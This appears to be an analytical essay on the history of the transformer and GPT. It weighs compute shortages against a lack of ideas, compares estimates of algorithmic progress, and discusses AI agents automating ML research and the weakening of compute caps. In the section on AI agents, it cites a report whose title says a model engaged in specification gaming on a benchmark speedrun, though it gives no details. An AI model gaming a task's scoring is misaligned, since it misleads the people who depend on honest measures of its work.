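Barnett's cap of eight H100s is extremely generous by the standards of 2012, so it counts less against the compute-limited explanation than the small number of cards suggests. An H100 does up to 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so eight of them match the peak speed of about 5,000 GTX 580s, which would have cost $2.5 million at launch prices. Even the 800 K40s in Google's architecture search had a lower combined peak speed than four H100s.

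A cap of 64 GTX 580s would be more realistic for that year. Of the innovations for which Barnett gives the hardware's speed, only the transformer, subword tokens, and a technique for programming graphics cards used hardware below that cap. Most of the others came later, and researchers tend to use whatever machines they have. The amount of arithmetic grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a significant amount of it. Many of these experiments could also have run for longer on slower hardware, so we can't conclude from the list that the later ideas would have been impossible in 2012.

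Barnett's totals leave out failed trials and the earlier research that each paper built on. Both omissions matter for the transformer, because Parmar tested countless variants. If the published experiments used only a tenth of the total compute, the search would have taken 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, five times as much as GPT-1. That is still only a fifth of what Google used for its architecture search, but far more than a university group with two or three graphics cards could manage.

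### Ideas that suit the chips

Computing can influence which ideas succeed even when there is plenty of it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the usual processors fetched data from memory through one narrow channel, which made large matrix multiplications slow. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics cards, which companies had developed for games and films, could do those multiplications in parallel.

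The transformer benefited from this kind of luck, because it suits graphics cards much better than an LSTM does. Vaswani's team used dot products to compare queries with keys partly because fast code for them already existed. The 2014 method, which computes each score with a small neural network, needs a similar amount of arithmetic in theory but runs more slowly.

However, the graphics cards of 2010 would already have suited the transformer, so hardware can explain why it displaced the LSTM, but not why that took until 2017. Software, which Hooker counts as part of the hardware lottery, is a more likely explanation for the delay. In 2012 few people could have written their own fast code for a new kind of network, as Krizhevsky had to for AlexNet. By 2017 Britz and colleagues could build their experiments on TensorFlow, Google's general software for neural networks.

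Other designs may have lost the lottery without anyone noticing. Hooker mentions capsule networks, an unusual design for recognizing images, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics cards. Few people will spend years improving a network that slow to train, so nobody knows how good it could have been. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about chips optimized for transformers, which could put text diffusion, a different way of generating text, at a disadvantage.

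### Which explanation fits the history better?

If computing power was the limit, the parts of the recipe should have appeared as experiments became affordable, and the finished model soon afterwards. A shortage of ideas could have left the parts unused for a long time, however cheap computing became. The last essential part appeared only 18 months before the transformer and 30 months before GPT-1, which favors computing power as the explanation. So does the date of residual connections, because researchers discover that they need them only when they can train networks with many layers. But it took 25 years for anyone to connect fast weights with attention, which is easier to explain by a shortage of ideas.

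If computing power was the limit, the richest laboratory was the most likely to invent the transformer, whereas a student with a good idea and one graphics card could have done it if only ideas were lacking. Universities contributed several of the parts, including subword tokens and much of the work on attention, and Google put them together. Of the innovations on Barnett's list, 29 came from companies and only seven from universities, but the count may be skewed because companies tend to cite their own work. The transformer paper's experiments ran on a single machine that a university could have bought. Google probably gained more from having many experienced engineers and being able to run many trials at once.

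Finally, if computing power was the limit, discoveries should have surged when it became cheaper; otherwise, the lower price should have made little difference. Discoveries did surge in 2016 and 2017, but this was also after the 2014 attention paper, so either cheaper computing or the new idea could explain it. GPT-1 is more informative. OpenAI trained it on cards that NVIDIA had sold since 2016, before the transformer appeared, so it didn't have to wait for faster hardware. The last step, from the transformer to GPT-1, was missing only the idea of training a transformer on general text and reusing it.

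A shortage of computing power probably slowed experiments until around 2014 or 2015. Before then, most groups had only a few GPUs and little software for using more, which slowed the discovery of the transformer's parts. Afterwards, Google at least had enough computing power to find the transformer and GPT-1, but it used much of it to refine recurrent networks and image networks. Computing power remained the main limit on GPT-3 until about 2018.

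### Dates without the recipe

With better luck or better choices, the field could have developed the transformer unaided at the end of 2016, and GPT-1 perhaps six months later. This allows a year for putting together the parts, which were in print at the end of 2015. GPT-2 followed GPT-1 after eight months, and GPT-3 came 15 months after that. The table keeps those intervals for the likely dates, while the earliest dates assume that almost everything goes well.

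| Model | Actual date | Likely date with better choices | Earliest plausible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | mid-2017 | late 2016 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | early 2018 | mid-2017 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | mid-2019 | 2018 |

So better choices alone would have brought GPT-1 forward by about a year, or up to two with a great deal of luck. More computing power might have gained more time by helping researchers discover the model's components sooner. If many laboratories in 2012 had been willing to spend what Google spent on experiments in 2016, they would have trained very deep networks sooner and probably discovered the need for residual connections a year or two before 2015. Attention might also have come earlier, since neural translation needed fast graphics cards to compete with older methods. But some discoveries depended on others, and researchers would still have needed time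 to read, argue and make mistakes. A reasonable guess is that GPT-1 would have appeared in 2015 or 2016, two to three years before it actually did and about three years after a laboratory that knew how to build it could have trained it.

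## What does the case imply about unused potential today?

Algorithmic slack is the improvement that existing hardware could still deliver through methods nobody has yet found or adopted. There was a good deal of it in 2013, when a Stanford group had a cluster that could have trained GPT-1 in about a month but used it for work on images. One can argue that there is a good deal today as well. GPT came years later than it could have because researchers lacked an idea, and research still works in much the same way. So there are probably undiscovered ideas of comparable value that would let today's chips do far more than they do now.

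People made a similar argument soon after GPT-3. *Are we in an AI overhang?*, an essay from 2020, defines an overhang as a time when people could already build transformative AI but don't because nobody has realised it is possible. The essay estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost $5 million, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development. It warned that projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 might be only months away. Gwern replied in a comment that OpenAI's competitors had the money and the processors but lacked "the courage of their convictions". The budgets did allow projects of that size, but GPT-4, which probably came close to 100 times GPT-3's scale, didn't appear until March 2023. Even potential that people had publicly identified took nearly three years to use.

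### Does research now resemble research then?

A laboratory that knew the recipe could have built GPT-1 about five years earlier, but GPT-3 only two or three years earlier. The unused potential in 2012 was therefore largest for a small and rather weak model.

A missing idea explains only part of the delay. Until about 2014 or 2015, a shortage of computing power for experiments probably slowed the search too, but that explanation doesn't apply today. Training GPT-1 took OpenAI a month on eight GPUs. Eight H100s running at half their top speed would need about six hours, which costs around $140 at $3 per GPU per hour. Students can now afford experiments that only a few companies could run in 2016. An idea that can be shown to work in experiments of this size is unlikely to remain undiscovered for long.

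In another respect, research has become narrower. Between 2014 and 2017, different groups were improving recurrent networks, convolutions, attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Nearly all leading language models are now transformers or close relatives. A rival has to beat a design that thousands of people have tuned for nine years and that runs on chips and software suited to it. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research. If that is right, companies spent five years enlarging a known method and may have left a lot unexplored. Sutskever has a stake in this view, because he has raised $3 billion for a new company whose chances depend on ideas mattering more than size.

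Even a well-funded, active field can overlook something simple. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into a larger model and little of it into more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, formulas from Gundlach and colleagues give a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens under Kaplan's rule, and 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. Developers following the Chinchilla rule could match the first model's loss with 3.7 times less compute by changing only the model size and the amount of training text, without new chips or a new kind of network.

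In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and because finding it required training many big models. So unused potential can persist in a crowded field, though this correction was worth far less than the transformer.

The transformer is a poor basis for a forecast, because Gundlach and colleagues find only one change of its size between 2012 and 2023. If such ideas arrived at random, on average once every eleven years, the chance of another within five years would be 37%. But one event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the standard 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 1% to 92%. The choice of example is also biased, since people study the transformer because it succeeded.

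### How much did later methods add?

Whatever a later method could have added on old hardware was slack at the time, so past progress gives a rough measure of how much there used to be. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected the sizes, amounts of training text and perplexities of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their formula treats progress in methods as if it multiplied a model's parameters and text by a fixed factor each year:

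effective parameters = actual parameters × gᵗ

Here t is the number of years since a starting date and g is the yearly factor. A similar equation applies to text. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 gives about a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues call that extrapolation naive, and their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. Newer models tended to have both newer methods and more compute, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Ho and colleagues estimate that 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance came from larger models and more text, and 5 to 40% from better methods.

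Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000, which they date from 2012, by measuring individual changes and taking others from earlier studies. At the scale of 2023, their total is 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else they include | 2.6 |

Because the factors multiply, a logarithmic scale is the fair way to divide the gain among them. On that scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gain. The total gain is much smaller for small training runs. For a run that takes a transformer about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the measured gain over an LSTM is 7.9-fold, and allowances for mixture-of-experts layers, better text and better tokenizers raise it to 76-fold.

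Most of the unused potential in 2012 was therefore in one idea, but using it was equivalent to having hundreds of times as much compute only for someone who already had a lot. In half-hour experiments on a single gaming card, it was equivalent to having about eight times as much. The larger estimate is also much less certain because it extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude.

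Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain at only about 7-fold, with a range of 3 to 46. Their formula gives every transformer the same percentage reduction in loss, whatever its size, so it can't capture an advantage that grows with scale.

### One history, two rates of progress

Suppose a company adopts the transformer in 2018, never improves it again, and keeps training larger ones. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the LSTM's compute disadvantage by about 2.4. If an LSTM needed 100 times as much compute to match the transformer at the start, it would need 240 times as much after one tenfold increase and almost 600 times after two. The company's methods would therefore seem to improve every few years when compared with the LSTM, even though they haven't changed since 2018.

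Gundlach and colleagues work through a similar case with mixture-of-experts transformers, using the actual growth of training compute. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to ordinary transformers is zero.

Only improvements over today's best methods count as unused potential today. An estimate of 3-fold progress a year since 2012 doesn't mean that a company with a fixed number of chips can expect a 3-fold gain next year.

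Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, accepts much of this in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Another problem, Ho adds, is that the study assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and correcting this might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Yet Ho now guesses that progress is about 10-fold a year once training after pretraining is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two networks look so similar, and attributes the high measured rates mostly to better data and a few changes that help at large scale.

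### Why GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

In January 2026, Karpathy reported that a model trained with nanochat, a small public training program, beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. According to the announcement, quoted by Willison, training took 3.04 hours on eight H100s and cost about $73, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

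Byrnes suggests how the 600 might break down:

| Source of saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods | 5 |
| Software that uses the chips better | 2.5 |
| Better training text | 8 |

Byrnes presents this as plausible and did not check it in detail, but part of it can be checked against nanochat's log of runs. The log lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the 3.04-hour run, which is about 50% utilisation. If GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP, the compute fell 23-fold and the price per operation fell 26-fold. Byrnes's factors for learning methods and text imply a 40-fold fall in compute, and those for hardware and software imply a 15-fold fall in price per operation. That is decent agreement, given how uncertain GPT-2's training compute is.

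A 23-fold saving over seven years is about 1.6-fold a year. Patel and Han found the same rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training model designs from 2019 to 2025 on datasets from those years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the newer designs alone was worth 3.7 times the compute, and using the newer text alone was worth 12 times. Changing both was worth about 15 times, a third of the product of the two gains.

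The work on model design may still have been important. Patel and Han think its main value was in making huge training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Training runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP are too small to show that benefit. The gain from better text may also shrink in large models, and people can improve the filtering of the same web pages only so many times.

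Byrnes estimates that core methods have improved about 10-fold since 2018, excluding data and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes a factor of 2 to 3 to mixture-of-experts layers, less than 1.5 to five smaller changes together, and another 2 to tricks that Gundlach's team did not study. Gains from using the chips better are separate and limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100%.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about 4-fold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because of communication delays, and its engineers get it back to 60%. Someone might record a 1.5-fold gain from better methods, although the only lasting change is the number of chips.

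Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his readers raised good objections. Amodei was guessing the current rate and may not have meant it to apply to all seven years. The published designs of recent Chinese models include more than a dozen methods that Gundlach's team never tested, and one reader estimates that one of them, the Muon optimizer, gives about a 2-fold gain.

Another objection is that some unused potential lies in methods or data that one company has and others lack. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two public model families from 2023 and matched them on a test of common sense. Byrnes thinks DeepMind's huge collection of scanned books might explain the difference.

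The yearly rates are easier to compare side by side:

| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 3.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 2012–2023 | 76 | 1.5 |
| nanochat, compute only | 2019–2026 | about 23 | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | about 15 | 1.6 |
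| Byrnes, core methods only | 2018–2026 | about 10 | 1.3 |

The last four rows are the better guide to unused potential because they involve little or no growth in scale. If progress continues at 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, the next five years of methods and data will improve small models on today's hardware as much as using about 4 to 10 times the compute would. The figure could be much higher for the largest models, especially as these estimates leave out reinforcement learning after pretraining, where companies have made many of their recent gains.

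### Could one idea cause a sudden jump?

A tenfold gain spread over five years is very different from one that arrives in a month. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued about the pace of such gains in the same 2021 discussion where Christiano debated the LSTM's prospects with Gwern.

Christiano expected large leaps only where few people were working. He argued that as a field grows, its members find most improvements early and in small steps, and a small team can rarely beat everyone else by much. He said that within a few years, even a clever idea as useful as four times the compute would surprise him very much. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that with thousands or millions of contributors, individual discoveries tend to average out. An enormous leap just when AI was starting to speed up its own development would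 be a second coincidence.

Yudkowsky thought that many more ideas like the transformer remained to be found, and he doubted that companies paid people to look for them when safer work was available. He compared such ideas to the Wright brothers' aircraft, which flew when earlier machines had not and nobody could have predicted from trends in transport. He expected AI to need at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four.

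The transformer is an example in Yudkowsky's favor. Eight people at one company found a design that beat the best earlier single model for English-to-German translation with a sixth of the compute. That sixfold saving exceeds Christiano's factor of four, and Christiano conceded that gains of this kind counted against his view.

But the transformer did not cause a sudden jump in what AI could do. Translation scores rose by a point or two. Other groups were close to the same design, and most of its parts were several years old. Its several-hundred-fold advantage over LSTMs appears only at a scale that nobody reached with them. OpenAI needed three years and growing budgets to get from the transformer to GPT-3, and anyone could follow the intermediate steps. On this evidence, a small team can find a very valuable idea, but most of its value comes gradually, as people pay to scale it up.

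OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length is a later test of Christiano's prediction. OpenAI showed it in September 2024, when the field was already well funded and crowded. Other researchers estimate that early reasoning models improved on hard science and mathematics tests as much as they would have with 10 times the training compute, well above 4-fold, though each answer takes more compute to produce. However, Christiano's prediction was about discoveries that take little work compared with what everyone has already done, and OpenAI had worked on reasoning for years.

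Byrnes agrees with Christiano that people soon get close to the limit of any given approach, and takes the modest tenfold gain since 2018 as mild support. But unlike Christiano, he expects a sudden jump, because he thinks a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models. It would not depend on human text, and training it would take very little compute. Researchers could therefore test versions quickly and soon approach its limit on chips they already own.

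The history of GPT supports one part of this, that hardware good enough for a new method can be in laboratories for years while its owners use it for other things. But it points the other way on the amount of compute, since the transformer most helped those with the most compute, and each GPT was more useful than the last largely because it was bigger. Byrnes himself considers analogies with language models weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built.

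### AI systems that look for better methods

By late 2026, AI systems were doing part of the searching. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much this helps. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

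According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or near 3. Scores on Anthropic's index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

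These figures cover everything that makes a model better, including more chips and more training text, so they don't measure unused potential. But they suggest that any unused potential may shrink faster than it did after 2012.

A benchmark of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning tests more directly whether AI can invent methods. In each task, an agent has to improve one part of a learning system and show that the improvement also holds in other settings and at other scales. The agents fell far short of reliably beating human-designed methods, and tuning an existing method was easier for them than inventing a new one.

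Agents do better when a trial is short and has a clear score. Prime Intellect had them train a GPT with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. They started from a program that takes 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record in the public contest is 2,600. Like the survivors in dynomight's story, the agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. The changes that worked improved the optimizer.

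*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest with a small image classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened training, from 10.5 passes over the images to between 9 and 9.75. Fable, a newer model, came up with its own ideas. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that agents still lack creativity and judgement on longer, vaguer projects.

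AI agents will probably exhaust the improvements that quick trials can reveal before they find another architecture as important as the transformer. Better training text may be one source of those improvements. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that much of the past progress with data came from a routine that AI could follow: change the dataset, train a model, compare the scores. Agents can also remove the recurrence from a recurrent network, while Google's automated search of 2016 could only rearrange the inside of one.

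If the benefits of the most valuable ideas appear only in large runs, however, more researchers won't help much without more chips. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho argues that this makes it less likely that AI could improve itself explosively through software alone. Many changes also look good in small trials but fail in large ones. Ho still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at around 15%, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research.

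### What slack would mean for limits on hardware

Some proposals for making AI safer would cap the compute used in a training run or restrict who can buy advanced chips. Better methods weaken such limits over time. The table shows how much compute it would take in five years to train a model as good as one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Gain from methods and data per year | Compute needed after five years |
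|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1.6-fold | 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 1.3-fold a year, a regulator could keep up by occasionally lowering a cap on hardware. If it fell 10-fold a year, a model at today's frontier would come to need no more compute than GPT-2 did, and the cap would be almost useless.

The first two rows seem more realistic for anyone the cap keeps at a small scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute could substantially slow progress in methods, because the most valuable changes help only in large runs. Research would still continue, because about half of the innovations on Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s.

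Existing large models would weaken a cap further, because developers can train small models to imitate them. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT and took about 3% of the compute to train. Someone has to train the large model first, so a cap works better if it comes early.

A regulator who froze hardware at its 2012 level would probably have prevented GPT-3 but not GPT-1, and a very large company might still have managed to train GPT-2. Nobody in 2012 could have known this, because the language models of the day didn't show what 10²¹ FLOP could do. Anyone who sets a compute threshold today based on what current models can do risks underestimating what later models could do with the same compute, and should leave a wide margin.

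Knowledge of training methods needs protecting as well as the chips. Going by the dates for GPT-1, a laboratory that knew the method in 2012 would have gained about five years. Anthropic evidently thinks such information is valuable, because it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative and said it did not want competitors to use its secrets to speed up their own work. The redactions also keep outsiders from checking how quickly methods are improving, which a regulator would have to know to decide how often to lower a cap.
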